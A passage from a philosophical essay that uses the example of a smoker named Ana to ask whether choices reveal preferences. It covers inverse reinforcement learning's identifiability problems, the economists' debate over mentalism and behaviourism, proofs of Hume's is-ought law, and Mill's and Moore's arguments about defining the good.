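Watson later conceded that this was too simple, because people sometimes wholeheartedly do things they don't judge to be best. Ana might think smoking is stupid and still be entirely content to be a smoker. Frankfurt would probably class her with the happy addict, while Watson's original account implies that she doesn't value smoking. Someone who knew all of Ana's desires could still be unsure who is right.

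If Ana asks the shopkeeper not to serve her, or pays for a course on quitting, that is evidence that she doesn't value smoking, and an economist can record it as another choice. But these choices also need interpreting, since she may have paid for the course to stop her partner nagging.

### One behaviour, many rewards

Computer scientists study a more general version of this problem, called *inverse reinforcement learning*. They observe what an agent does over time and look for a reward function, which assigns numbers to situations and actions, that the agent could be trying to maximise. They usually assume that the agent cares about the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Rawat and Rust explain that economists who study sequences of choices independently arrived at nearly the same mathematics.

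Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out to describe all the reward functions for which a given way of behaving is optimal. One of them is always the function that is zero everywhere. If nothing Ana can do earns her any reward, every way of behaving earns a total of zero, so whatever she does is optimal. The zero function is the counterpart of the utility function that gives every basket the same number. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that no series of experiments in any environment can rule it out. To avoid this problem, Ng and Russell looked for a reward function under which the observed behaviour does better than the alternatives by a wide margin. This excludes the zero function by assuming that the agent had something to gain.

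Reward functions can also disagree about why the agent acts. Suppose Ana runs every morning. Running makes her fit the next day, resting makes her unfit, and she counts a reward tomorrow as worth 0.9 of the same reward today. Here are two reward functions for her:

| | She dislikes running and enjoys being fit | She enjoys running and doesn't care about being fit |
|---|---|---|
| Unfit, runs | −1 | 0.8 |
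| Unfit, rests | 0 | 0 |
| Fit, runs | 1 | 0.8 |
| Fit, rests | 2 | 0 |

An agent might run every morning whether she dislikes running or enjoys it. If she dislikes it, a run is worth −1 to her today and 2 tomorrow. She values tomorrow's 2 at 1.8 now, so the run's total value is 0.8. If she enjoys it, she gets the 0.8 immediately.

Rawat and Rust give the general recipe. If r is a reward function that fits the behaviour, then so is

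r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s),

where s is the present situation, a is the action, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next, β is the discount (here 0.9), and h is any function that gives each situation a number. In Ana's case, h is 2 when she is fit and 0 when she is not. The change moves reward from one day to another without affecting which action is best.

If someone invented a pill that kept Ana fit without exercise, the two accounts of her running would predict different behaviour. She would stop if she dislikes running and carry on if she enjoys it. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao and colleagues (2021) simulated an agent and knew both its exact optimal behaviour and how its world worked. The reward function they recovered reproduced the behaviour but did not match the true rewards. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues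 also proved that observing the agent in two environments that work differently enough lets us recover its rewards up to a constant.

### Dividing behaviour into a reward and a planner

That result assumes that the agent pursues its rewards well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person using a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill, biases and blunders. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

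Three such pairs for Ana on a Friday are:

| Planner | Reward for cigarettes | Reward for fruit | Ana buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | cigarettes |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | cigarettes |
| Indifferent: buys cigarettes whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | cigarettes |

Ana may want the cigarettes she buys and be good at getting what she wants, or hate them and reliably get what she hates, or want nothing in particular and buy them automatically. Watching her in other shops, at other prices or with a fitness pill on the shelf won't show which is true. Suppose a planner p, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour, fits everything she would ever do when combined with rewards R. Then −R fits equally well when combined with a planner that reverses all rewards and then does what p would do, because the two reversals cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann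 prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data wouldn't solve the problem.

Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest theory that fits the data, cannot be relied on to single out the sensible account of Ana. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a thing's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that produces all of Ana's behaviour is 10,000 characters long. Any pair that fits her also produces her behaviour when we apply the planner to the rewards, so no such pair can have a program much shorter than that. The indifferent pair's program is only slightly longer, because it consists of the program for her behaviour, a line that ignores the rewards and a line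 that sets them to zero. A pair whose planner picks the highest reward is just as short if we define the reward as 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else. These silly accounts are therefore always among the simplest. The mirror image of a sensible account is also almost as simple as the original, since its program needs only two added minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is probably a good deal longer than the silly ones, because it must specify how far people go wrong and where. For example, it would have to capture the results of an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, with an apparently larger effect for chocolate than for wine. It could turn out that a few wants and habits generate everything Ana does, and that the sensible account is the shortest. Even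 then, adding a little to it would produce a silly account, such as "Do whatever a person with these wants and habits would do, and set the rewards to zero." Watching Ana for another year would not increase the difference in length.

Nobody thinks that Ana flawlessly pursues what she hates. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree, but they would say that we are relying on a premise we did not learn by watching her. They call such premises "normative assumptions" and describe their result as an instance of Hume's problem, with the reward function in place of "ought".

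That comparison is only partly right. If the reward function stands for what Ana in fact wants, then a claim about it is as factual as a claim about her blood pressure, and the missing premise could be an ordinary psychological claim, such as that people usually manage to get what they want. That premise is hard to test because we would need a way to find out what people want that doesn't already assume it. Hume's law applies more directly if we choose the planner by asking which of Ana's choices *should* count as mistakes. People often make the factual and normative judgments together, as when they say that Ana can't really want to smoke because it would be stupid.

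### What extra assumptions can recover

Much of the later work is about how much we can learn from behaviour if we add a particular assumption. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out, for several kinds of data, which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data, and when this matters. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that we often don't need a unique answer, because all the plausible reward functions may lead to the same outcome. For example, we can decide whether to lay out Ana's running shoes without knowing why she runs, but we need to know why she runs to decide whether to offer her the pill.

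A popular assumption is that people choose noisily, and that the noise has a particular form, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality. For a single choice, it implies that

P(cigarettes) ÷ P(fruit) = exp[(R(cigarettes) − R(fruit)) ÷ σ],

where σ measures how noisy she is. If we set σ to 1 and Ana buys cigarettes nine Fridays out of ten, the difference in reward is the logarithm of 9, about 2.2. If she bought them three Fridays out of four, it would be about 1.1, so her desire for cigarettes over fruit would be half as strong. Afriat's theorem gives no such intensities. Here they come from the assumed link between how often she chooses something and how much she wants it. If habit makes her buy cigarettes nine times out of ten, the calculation still gives 2.2.

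*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an agent that is still learning to act well, and shows that what we can infer about its preferences depends on how rational we assume it is. If we assume only that its average shortfall from the best it could have done shrinks towards zero, then in general its behaviour reveals only which action it likes best in each situation, not how it ranks the others. If we assume it is Boltzmann rational, we can estimate its rewards with a known limit on the error. But people aren't perfectly Boltzmann rational, because that would require knowing the exact value of every action.

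Another approach assumes that the people we observe are at least doing better than some alternative. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies demonstrators who make mistakes, and again finds that their behavior fits uninformative reward functions, such as one that is the same everywhere. It suggests choosing the reward function that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a baseline known or assumed to be much worse, such as acting at random. For Ana, this would rule out both the zero function and the hypothesis that she hates cigarettes, since a person who always gets what she hates would do better by choosing at random. The assumption is modest for most of what people do but much less safe for addiction, because whether Ana does better by her own values than someone who shops at random is close to the question we were asking.

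In his posts about Alice, Armstrong is fairly optimistic. In real life, we would soon find out whether she is after Bob or the money by seeing how she responds when he flirts, or what she tells her closest friends. This works because we assume that Alice is like other people, and people's assumptions about one another are broadly similar. Armstrong therefore suggests identifying those assumptions and using them. A commenter objected that the assumptions are as hard to infer from behaviour as the preferences were. Armstrong agreed, but thinks we can infer them by looking inside the head. Two people who act identically could still differ in how they picture their situation and in which outcomes they label as better. The theorem concerns only behaviour, so it does not rule out this approach. However, the approach requires the further assumption that those labels are the person's preferences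 and, as the commenter said, far better brain science than anyone had.

### What economists mean by "preference"

Some economists would say that this is beside the point, because they never meant to describe what goes on in anyone's head. The best-known statement of this view is Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in it: that economists should test their theories only against evidence about choices, that theories which predict the same choices have the same content, and that a theory should represent people's choices, ideally as the maximising of some function.

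Dietrich and List argue that preferences are real mental states, and that economists should treat them as physicists treat electrons. They argue that what counts as evidence in any science can change. Even if choices were the only evidence, a theory could be about something else, just as archaeologists dig up pots but form theories about how people lived. *How mindless is standard economics really?* adds that standard economics already relies on evidence other than choices, because parts of it have content that no choice procedure could reveal.

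Another objection, which Beck (2024) sets out in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, is that if Ana's preference for cigarettes simply *is* her pattern of choosing them, it can't explain why she buys them. Samuelson had made much the same complaint about utility. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that we can explain something without naming its cause, by showing that it belongs to a pattern that covers many other cases. On this view, Ana's preference helps explain this Friday's purchase because the same ordering accounts for her purchases at many other prices.

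Thoma (2021), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists must know something about beliefs, since otherwise they would get Romeo's options wrong. But Thoma thinks they can use beliefs to decide how to describe the options and still treat preferences as patterns of choice. Beck discusses another of Thoma's examples, a woman who drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings. To represent her choices with one preference ordering, an economist has to rank "coffee on a day without an important meeting" and "tea before an important meeting". Hardly anyone consciously forms preferences about options described in this much detail, because people usually just want a coffee. Thoma concludes that the economist's ordering doesn't describe a mental state.

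Beck replies that a mental state needn't be conscious. It could be whatever mechanism makes an agent choose coffee on some days and tea on others. If we have seen her only on ordinary days, when she chooses coffee, we might conclude that she always prefers it. That conclusion fits all her past choices but is wrong about the mechanism. This is a good objection to identifying preferences with past choices. It is less effective against someone who also counts the choices she *would* make, because they too can say that the conclusion is wrong.

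Francesco Guala's view in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019) lies somewhere between these views. Guala argues that preferences are dispositions to choose, which depend on beliefs and can have quite different bases. In a person the basis may be a conscious judgment or a habit, and in a firm it may be a set of procedures. We can attribute a preference without knowing its basis, just as we can call a glass fragile without knowing its molecular structure. This fits how economists work, since they apply the same theory to shoppers and companies.

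If "preference" means only a pattern of choice, the inference from Ana's ordering to her preferences can't fail, because there is nothing left to infer. Economists can use the word this way, and it may be the best usage for predicting sales. But then the unwilling addict prefers the drug and the loyal prisoner prefers silence in the same sense that someone who loves fruit prefers fruit. The writer of the tobacco memo would need to explain why it is good for people to get whatever they are disposed to choose, whatever their reasons. That claim is harder to believe than the claim that it is good for people to get what they want after thinking about it, or what they think worth having. If the writer relies on either of those claims instead, Ana's receipts are no longer enough, and somebody has to find out what she wants and why.

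## Checking whether facts alone can yield an ought

Suppose somebody has compiled all this into a complete file on Ana. It lists every purchase she has made, what she would buy at other prices, and what she craves, enjoys and values. It contains no normative words, such as "ought". If Hume's law is true, nobody can validly conclude from the file that Ana ought to value smoking, however many more facts they add.

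An old doctrine holds that premises already contain whatever validly follows from them. This is true of syllogisms, such as "All smokers cough; Ana is a smoker; so Ana coughs." The logic textbook that Hume probably knew was mostly about syllogisms, as Pigden points out in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* (1989). But modern logicians recognise many other forms of valid argument, and in some of them the conclusion contains a word that the premises lack.

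### Prior's dilemma

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior defended Hume's law in a 1949 book but gave it up in *The autonomy of ethics* (Prior, 1960). His argument there starts from the premise that tea-drinking is common in England. It follows that either the English commonly drink tea or every New Zealander ought to be shot, because an "either/or" sentence is true whenever one of its halves is. Suppose instead that tea-drinking is not common in England. Together with the same either/or sentence, this implies that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

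We can build the same pair of arguments from Ana's choices:

- **Adding an ought.** Ana bought cigarettes. Therefore, either Ana bought cigarettes or Ana ought to value smoking.
- **Extracting an ought.** Ana did not buy cigarettes. Either Ana bought cigarettes or Ana ought to value smoking. Therefore, Ana ought to value smoking.

Both arguments are valid. If the either/or sentence is normative, the adding argument goes from a fact to a normative conclusion. If it isn't, the extracting argument goes from only factual premises to a plainly normative conclusion. Hume's law seems to be false either way.

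Nobody could use these arguments to advise Ana. If our only reason to believe the either/or sentence is that she bought cigarettes, we can't then assume that she didn't. If we have some other reason to believe it, we presumably already had a reason to think she ought to value smoking before we made the argument. Prior's colleague J. M. Shorter made a similar complaint in 1961, that the examples are useless to anyone trying to decide what to do. He was right, but this doesn't answer Prior, because Hume's law is a claim about every argument and Shorter had no proof that all the counterexamples would be useless in this way.

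Another of Prior's examples is closer to the way people argue about choices. Undertakers are church officers, so if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent. Similarly, Ana regularly buys cigarettes, so if people ought to value what they regularly buy, Ana ought to value cigarettes. This is the tobacco memo's argument with the bridge premise moved into the conclusion. The facts establish this conditional conclusion, but they give Ana no reason to value cigarettes until somebody defends the claim that people ought to value what they regularly buy.

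### Two repairs that replace words

Pigden noticed that Prior's method can also derive conclusions about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them. If tea-drinking is common in England, then either it is common there or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. Yet nobody thinks we can learn anything about hedgehogs from facts about tea. Pigden says a word occurs *vacuously* in the conclusion of a valid argument if the argument stays valid when we replace that word throughout the conclusion with any other expression of the same grammatical type. In the adding argument, "ought to" is vacuous, because the argument is still valid if it ends "or Ana refuses to value smoking".

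The undertaker argument also passes this test if we replace both "oughts" together. Its conclusion then becomes "If people loathe what they regularly buy, then Ana loathes cigarettes." Prior had considered a similar test but replaced the "oughts" one at a time, which made this example look like a real exception.

Pigden then proved that if a non-logical word is missing from the premises of a valid argument, it can occur only vacuously in the conclusion, meaning that the argument stays valid when the word is replaced by any other of the same grammatical type. Suppose a valid argument has no "ought" in its premises, but replacing "ought to" with "refuses to" in its conclusion would let the premises be true and the conclusion false. We could then reinterpret "ought" to mean "refuses" without affecting the premises, so they could be true while the original conclusion was false. This is impossible,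 because an argument is valid only if no interpretation makes its premises true and its conclusion false.

If the file entailed "Ana ought to value smoking", it would also entail both "Ana is willing to value smoking" and "Ana is unwilling to value smoking". Those two statements contradict each other, so a true file can't entail that Ana ought to value smoking.

This proof requires "ought" to be a word that we may reinterpret. When we test an argument, we may not reinterpret logical words such as "not" and "all", because otherwise almost nothing would be valid. Deontic logicians, who study the logic of obligation and permission, treat "ought" as a logical word with its own laws. Most of their systems include the law that nobody both ought to do something and ought not to do it. In those systems, the file, like any other set of premises, implies that it is not the case that Ana both ought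 to smoke and ought not to. This "ought" isn't vacuous, because replacing it with "might" makes the sentence false, since she might smoke and might not.

Pigden answers that this is not a law of logic. Some moral outlooks allow tragic situations in which people ought to do each of two incompatible things. Those outlooks may be mistaken, but they are not self-contradictory. But this answer makes Hume's law depend on an unpopular view about deontic logic.

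Schurz (1997), in *The Is-Ought Problem*, avoids that dependence by keeping "ought" fixed and replacing the predicates under it. If Ana bought cigarettes, it follows that either she bought cigarettes or she ought to value smoking. It follows equally that either she bought cigarettes or she ought to *despise* smoking. Schurz supplied the proof that Shorter lacked, and it covers a wide range of logics, as Pigden explains in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*. Whenever premises without "ought" yield a conclusion with one, we can replace the predicates under the "ought" with any others and the inference stays valid. So the premises can never support valuing smoking over despising it.

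Schurz's result holds only for logics without *bridge principles*, which are laws in which the same clause can appear both inside and outside an "ought". An example is "If Ana wants something to be so, it ought to be so." A logician who adopted this as a law could derive an ought from each of Ana's wants in the file. The law provides the same kind of link as the bridge premises in earlier sections, but it is part of the rules of inference, where a reader is less likely to notice it.

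In *Is, Ought, and Cut*, Gratzl and Pavlović (2023) prove a narrower thesis, that in several deontic logics no purely normative conclusion follows non-trivially from purely descriptive premises. This thesis doesn't apply to Prior's either/or sentence, which mixes descriptive and normative parts.

### Changing which worlds are ideal

Gillian Russell's proof does cover the mixtures, and it doesn't need a list of normative words. Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022), uses *models*, which are simplified pictures of what could be the case. Each model contains a set of possible worlds, one of which is the actual world. At least one world in the set is ideal, or "superb", as Russell calls it. Two rules link these worlds to normative sentences:

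- "It ought to be that φ" is true when φ is true at *every* ideal world.
- "It is permissible that φ" is true when φ is true at *some* ideal world.

An ordinary factual sentence is true when it is true at the actual world. Here is a small model for Ana, who in fact buys cigarettes and wishes she didn't:

| World | Ana bought cigarettes | Ana wants cigarettes | Ana values smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
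| Actual | yes | yes | no |
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | no | no | no |

In this model, world A is the only ideal world. Ana values smoking there, so "Ana ought to value smoking" is true. "Ana bought cigarettes" is also true, because she bought them in the actual world.

If we now make B the only ideal world and change nothing else, "Ana bought cigarettes" is still true of the actual world. But "Ana ought to value smoking" is now false, because Ana doesn't value smoking in B. In this model she made the purchase and the ought is false, so the purchase doesn't entail the ought.

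Adding the rest of the file makes no difference, because the two models differ only in which world is ideal. Her cravings and opinions are facts about the actual world, and facts about what she could have bought concern other worlds, but all of these facts are the same in both models. The opposite conclusion doesn't follow either. Suppose the file includes a scan of Ana's lungs and someone infers that she ought *not* to value smoking. The scan is the same in both models, but the conclusion is true when B is the only ideal world and false when A is.

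Russell calls this kind of change an *S-shift*. A sentence is normative if it is true in some model and an S-shift of that model makes it false. Otherwise it is descriptive. The theorem is then:

Descriptive premises do not entail a normative conclusion unless the conclusion is true in every S-shift of every model in which the premises are true.

To prove this, suppose the "unless" clause doesn't hold. Then there is a model where the premises are true, and an S-shift of it where the conclusion is false. Since the premises are descriptive, the shift can't have made them false, so the shifted model has true premises and a false conclusion.

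Prior's adding argument shows why the "unless" clause is there. The either/or sentence counts as normative because a shift can make it false in a model where Ana bought nothing. Once we assume that she did buy cigarettes, the sentence is true whichever worlds are ideal, so the argument is valid and falls under the clause. The premises of the extracting argument, taken together, are already normative, so it isn't an exception either. If Ana bought nothing, the either/or sentence can be true only because she values smoking at every ideal world, and a shift can change that.

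The "unless" clause holds whenever descriptive premises entail a conclusion, because a shift that can't falsify the premises can't falsify anything that follows from them. So the theorem alone never shows that a particular argument is invalid. To show that, we have to find a shift that falsifies the conclusion, as we did with world B. Russell expected some critics to call the theorem trivial. *A Farewell to Fragility*, Humberstone's 2024 critical notice of Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment* (2023), quotes the book's reply that Hume's law was never esoteric mathematics, so a simple proof counts in favour of this way of stating it. That reply seems fair, as long as nobody expects the theorem to supply the shift.

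For a plain ought, the shift is easy to find. If a model contains even one world where Ana doesn't value smoking, we can make it the only ideal world, and "Ana ought to value smoking" becomes false. So in this logic, descriptive facts entail that she ought to value smoking only if they entail that she could not fail to value it. Even a lifetime of receipts doesn't entail that.

### Which sentences count as normative

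An earlier version of the proof, in Russell and Greg Restall's *Barriers to Implication* (2010), counted a sentence as normative only if a suitable change could make it false in *every* model where it was true. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, objected that "Every citizen ought to vote" fails this test, because in a model with no citizens it is true whatever is ideal. The sentence isn't descriptive on their definitions either, so the proof didn't cover an obviously moral sentence. The objection was a good one, and Russell's newer definition meets it by requiring only one model where a shift makes the sentence false.

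Humberstone approves of that change but dislikes another. Russell asks whether the premises are descriptive as a set, whereas Hume's question was about the premises individually. A descriptive set can contain a normative premise. For example, "Ana bought cigarettes" and "either Ana bought cigarettes or she ought to value smoking" form a descriptive set, because the first sentence guarantees the second whichever worlds are ideal, but the second is normative by itself. Despite this change, Russell's theorem still covers every argument that Hume had in mind, because if no shift can falsify any of the premises individually, no shift can falsify them together.

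Humberstone also compares Russell's account with one that Toomas Karmo published in 1988. For Karmo, whether a sentence is ethical can vary from world to world. In a world where Ana bought cigarettes, the either/or sentence is true under any ethical standard, so it isn't ethical there, but in a world where she didn't, its truth depends on the standard, so it is ethical. Prior's dilemma then disappears, because the either/or sentence has only one status in any one world. Russell objects that a sentence's status should depend on its content, which is the same whatever Ana buys. Humberstone grants this, but Karmo's version is useful in practice because we usually know what Ana bought and can see at once whether an either/or sentence gives us any information about what she ought to do.

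A further criticism matters more for bridge premises. Humberstone notes that "all Fs ought to G" has several possible logical forms, and thinks that a satisfying treatment of many of the proposed counterexamples would have to compare them. Take the premise that people ought to value what they want. It could mean either of these:

- If Ana wants cigarettes, then it ought to be that she values them.
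- It ought to be that, if Ana wants cigarettes, she values them.

The premise and the fact that Ana wants cigarettes together entail that she ought to value them if the premise takes the first form, but not if it takes the second. If B is the only ideal world, the second form is true because Ana neither wants nor values cigarettes there. But it is false that she ought to value them, even though she actually wants them. She could comply with the second form just as well by ceasing to want them. The second form sounds more plausible because it requires only that wants and values agree. Someone who defends it and then reasons with the first has changed the premise without noticing.

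### Ought implies can

Most people accept that nobody ought to do what they can't do. In 1964 George Mavrodes pointed out that this seems to refute Hume's law. If "Ana ought to quit" implies "Ana can quit", then "Ana can't quit" implies "it is not true that Ana ought to quit". The premise is a fact about Ana, and the conclusion denies an ought. In Russell's logic the conclusion also amounts to a permission, because if it isn't true that Ana ought to quit, she is permitted not to.

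Russell accepts that the argument is valid in these models and places it under the "unless" clause. Every ideal world is a possible world, so if Ana quits in no possible world, she quits in no ideal world, and no shift can change that.

But this validity comes from how Russell built the models. They require every ideal world to be possible, which assumes that nothing impossible is ever required of anyone. Schurz classifies "ought implies can" as a bridge principle because the same clause appears under "ought" on one side and outside it on the other. Pigden denies that it is a law of logic and gives Martin Luther as a counterexample. Luther held that God foreknows everything necessarily, which implies that every human act is necessary. He also held that God forbids some of those acts. So on Luther's view, people ought to refrain from things they can't avoid. Pigden doesn't think this view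 is sensible, only that it isn't self-contradictory, which seems right. So anyone who excuses Ana because she can't quit is relying on a widely shared moral principle.

They also need a stronger fact than they are likely to have. In Russell's models, "can't" means that there is no possible world in which Ana quits, but four failed attempts show only that quitting is hard for her. A weaker sense of "can't" might still excuse her, but the principle would then have to use that weaker sense, which would make it more open to dispute.

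A companion principle lets us derive positive oughts. In these models, whatever is true at every possible world is true at every ideal one, so what must be so ought to be so. Vranas used this inference, from "necessary" to "obligatory", as a counterexample to the 2010 version of the proof. Pigden reports that Schurz showed that, even if we add both principles to the logic, we can derive from the facts that something ought to be so only if we can also derive that it *is* so. If the file proved that Ana could not possibly stop smoking, we could conclude that she ought to smoke, and also that she does. We couldn't use such an ought to guide or criticise her, because she couldn't fail to comply with it.

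### What the proofs leave open

Pigden has argued for decades that none of this shows that values can't be facts. We can't derive conclusions about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them, yet nobody thinks hedgehogs are separate from the rest of nature. Schurz's version worries Pigden more, because it depends on how "ought" in particular behaves. That might suggest that moral claims are special, and perhaps that they express attitudes or prescriptions instead of stating facts.

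Russell's proof removes much of this worry because it also applies to subjects other than ethics. Fifty-two Fridays of receipts don't entail that Ana will buy cigarettes next Friday, because we can hold the past fixed and change the future so that the prediction is false. Facts about particular smokers don't entail a claim about all smokers, because we can add a smoker for whom the claim is false. Pigden (2025), in a review of *Barriers to Entailment*, concludes that Russell's theorem provides no support for a strong distinction between fact and value. The gap between past and future doesn't show that claims about next Friday lack a truth value. Similarly, "Ana ought to value smoking" may state a fact. The theorem implies only that we can't deduce it from the rest of the file.

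Some philosophers think that the *supervenience* of the normative on the factual also threatens Hume's law. Supervenience means that there can be no normative difference without a factual one. If Bea is exactly like Ana in every factual respect, for example, it seems impossible that Ana ought to value smoking and Bea ought not to. But if the facts fix what Ana ought to value, they seem to entail it. Moving the ideal world from A to B also looks illegitimate, because we kept every fact about Ana the same but changed what she ought to value.

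Pigden replies in the review that a link can be necessary without being a truth of logic. Perhaps it is necessary that anyone in exactly Ana's circumstances ought to value smoking, but the sentence stating this would still not be true in virtue of its logical form. Pigden elsewhere uses the example of water. People had to discover that water is H₂O, and they couldn't have deduced it from sentences about rain and lakes. Similarly, a shifted model describes a combination that logic alone doesn't exclude, even if things could not really have been that way.

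This saves Hume's law only as a thesis about logical form. If entailment means that the premises can't be true while the conclusion is false, for whatever reason, then a necessary link between natural and moral properties would let the complete facts about Ana entail what she ought to value. Philosophers who think these properties are distinct have to explain why they should be necessarily connected. Zangwill (2018), in *Brutalist Non-naturalism and Hume's Principle*, tries to ease the worry that such connections would be mysterious.

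Even if supervenience is true, it gives very little help to someone who has the file. It implies that Ana and Bea ought to value the same things, but not which things. Ana's choices are also only a small part of the facts on which the ought would supervene. A third woman could buy exactly what Ana buys but have no daughter and no wish to quit, and supervenience allows that she ought to value something different.

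Neither Pigden's proof nor Russell's rules out a definition that links facts to oughts. As Pigden explains, "Fritz is a bachelor" doesn't imply "Fritz has no wife" by logical form alone, because we could reinterpret "bachelor" to mean a married man. Yet almost everyone accepts the inference because of what "bachelor" in fact means. Similarly, if "Ana ought to value smoking" simply meant "Ana would want to smoke if she had thought it through", the file could settle whether she ought to value it. Changing the ideal world while holding her wants fixed would then be like imagining a bachelor with a wife. Someone who wants to get from Ana's desires to what is good for her, or to what she ought to value, could therefore accept every theorem in this section and argue about what the words mean.

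## Defining the good as what is desired

The simplest definition that could let us infer what is good for Ana from what she desires is that "good for Ana" means "desired by Ana". John Stuart Mill is the philosopher most often accused of relying on this definition.

### Mill on the visible and the desirable

In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill tries to show that happiness is desirable, and the only thing desirable as an end. He writes that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. Likewise, the "sole evidence" that anything is desirable is that people actually desire it. Mill concludes that since each person desires his own happiness, each person's happiness is a good to that person.

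G. E. Moore attacked this comparison in the chapter on Hedonism in *Principia Ethica* (1903). "Visible" means "able to be seen", so seeing a thing proves that it is visible. But Moore points out that "desirable" means what people ought to desire, not what they are able to desire, just as "detestable" means what they ought to detest. Ana's craving therefore proves that people can desire cigarettes, but not that they ought to.

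Mill wrote "evidence", however, and something can be evidence of desirability without being part of its definition. Orsi, in *Mill's Proof and the Guise of the Good*, describes a reading by Geoffrey Sayre-McCord on which Mill's point is about appearances. If an apple looks red, that is normally some evidence that it is red. Orsi sets out the corresponding argument about desire:

1. Whatever we desire appears desirable to us.
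2. The way things appear is normally evidence of how they are, although other evidence can outweigh it.
3. So our desiring a thing is some evidence that it is desirable.

One difficulty is that Mill compares "desirable" with "visible", not "red", and it is odd to say that an object we see *appears visible*. Orsi replies that when we conclude that something is visible, we conclude that it is really there. Both of Mill's inferences would then go from appearance to reality.

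Mill's other remarks do not settle the matter. He writes that thinking of an object as desirable for itself and thinking of it as pleasant are "one and the same thing". Orsi combines this with Mill's view that we find pleasant whatever we desire to show that Mill accepted the first premise. But *J. S. Mill's "Proof" Of The Principle Of Utility* (1957) cites the same remark as a clear case of Mill treating "desired" as entailing "desirable", and adds that it is very hard to make everything he says consistent. Millgram (2000) argues in *Mill's proof of the principle of utility* that, at the end of a chain of justification, "desirable" for Mill just means "desired", so this step of the proof is a deliberate repetition.

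If Mill did mean that desire is evidence of desirability, his argument avoids Moore's objection but proves less. Orsi concedes that other evidence could show that happiness is not desirable, and that the argument doesn't support Mill's claim that desire is the "sole" evidence. For example, if nobody minded people destroying trees for fun, there might still be other evidence that it was undesirable.

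The first premise is also doubtful. Watson's squash player wants to smash his opponent's face and sees no good in it. Mill himself mentions people who feel a strong impulse to throw themselves off a precipice. Orsi answers that such "fixed ideas" do not produce real desires, and that habitual desires whose objects we no longer find pleasant are desires only in a secondary sense. This saves the premise by making it apply to fewer cases. If Ana now buys cigarettes purely from habit, they may not appear desirable to her, and then her buying them is no evidence that they are desirable.

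The second premise is a bridge premise because it links appearances of value to value. We trust our eyes partly because we can check them by touch and measurement, and it is not obvious how we would check our desires. Mill also needs a premise to get from what is desirable to what people should do. Priestley (1985), in *Mill's Utilitarianism*, identifies it as the claim that people should do whatever has the most desirable consequences, which Mill assumes without stating explicitly.

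### Moore's open question

Moore wanted to refute every definition of "good" in factual terms, not only Mill's. In *Desiring to Desire*, Pigden finds two arguments in *Principia Ethica* that readers often treat as one.

Moore took the earlier argument from Henry Sidgwick, and it works well against the tobacco memo. Suppose the memo's writer claims that what Ana chooses is good for her, and defends this by saying that "good for her" just means "what she chooses". The claim then amounts to "what Ana chooses is what Ana chooses", which is true by definition but gives no reason to oppose a tax.

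As Pigden notes, this argument doesn't affect definitions with a different purpose. In 1897 Bertrand Russell suggested to a secret Cambridge society that the good is what we desire to desire. He meant the definition to explain why people who think something good usually have a motive to pursue it, not to recommend that people pursue whatever they desire to desire.

Moore's own invention, the open-question argument, applies to Russell's definition too. In Pigden's reconstruction, it goes as follows:

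1. For any factual description X, "Are X things good?" is an open question, meaning that someone can understand all the words and still doubt the answer. ("Are bachelors unmarried?" is not open.)
2. If two expressions mean the same, every competent speaker can see this on reflection.
3. So "good" does not mean the same as any factual description.
4. The meaning of a word like "good" is the property it stands for, so words with different meanings stand for different properties.
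5. So goodness is not identical with any factual property.

Moore's main example was Russell's definition of the good as what we want to want. Suppose Ana wants to want cigarettes, perhaps because she admires the smokers in old films. We can still ask whether it is good that she wants to want them, and we don't seem to be asking whether she also wants to want to want to want them. Moore concluded that because we understand this doubt, we must have two different notions in mind.

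### Open questions and identities

Step 4 is false. "Water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning, but they stand for the same stuff. Similarly, "good" and "what people desire" could differ in meaning even if goodness were the property of being what people desire. Cornell realists hold that moral properties are identical with natural ones in the way that water is identical with H₂O. Pigden suggests that Bob Durrant, in 1970, was the first to notice that Moore needs step 4.

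Step 2 also has a problem. Philosophers analyse concepts because they hope to learn something. But if every correct analysis were obvious to every competent speaker, any analysis that taught us something would be wrong. This is the *paradox of analysis*, and it was awkward for Moore, who spent much of his career analysing concepts.

Pigden defends a weaker version of the argument. If some competent speakers can clearly conceive of something that fits a proposed definition but isn't good, that is fallible evidence against the definition. We have to test each definition separately. "Good for Ana means whatever she buys" does very badly on this test, because Ana can say that her purchases are bad for her without misusing any word.

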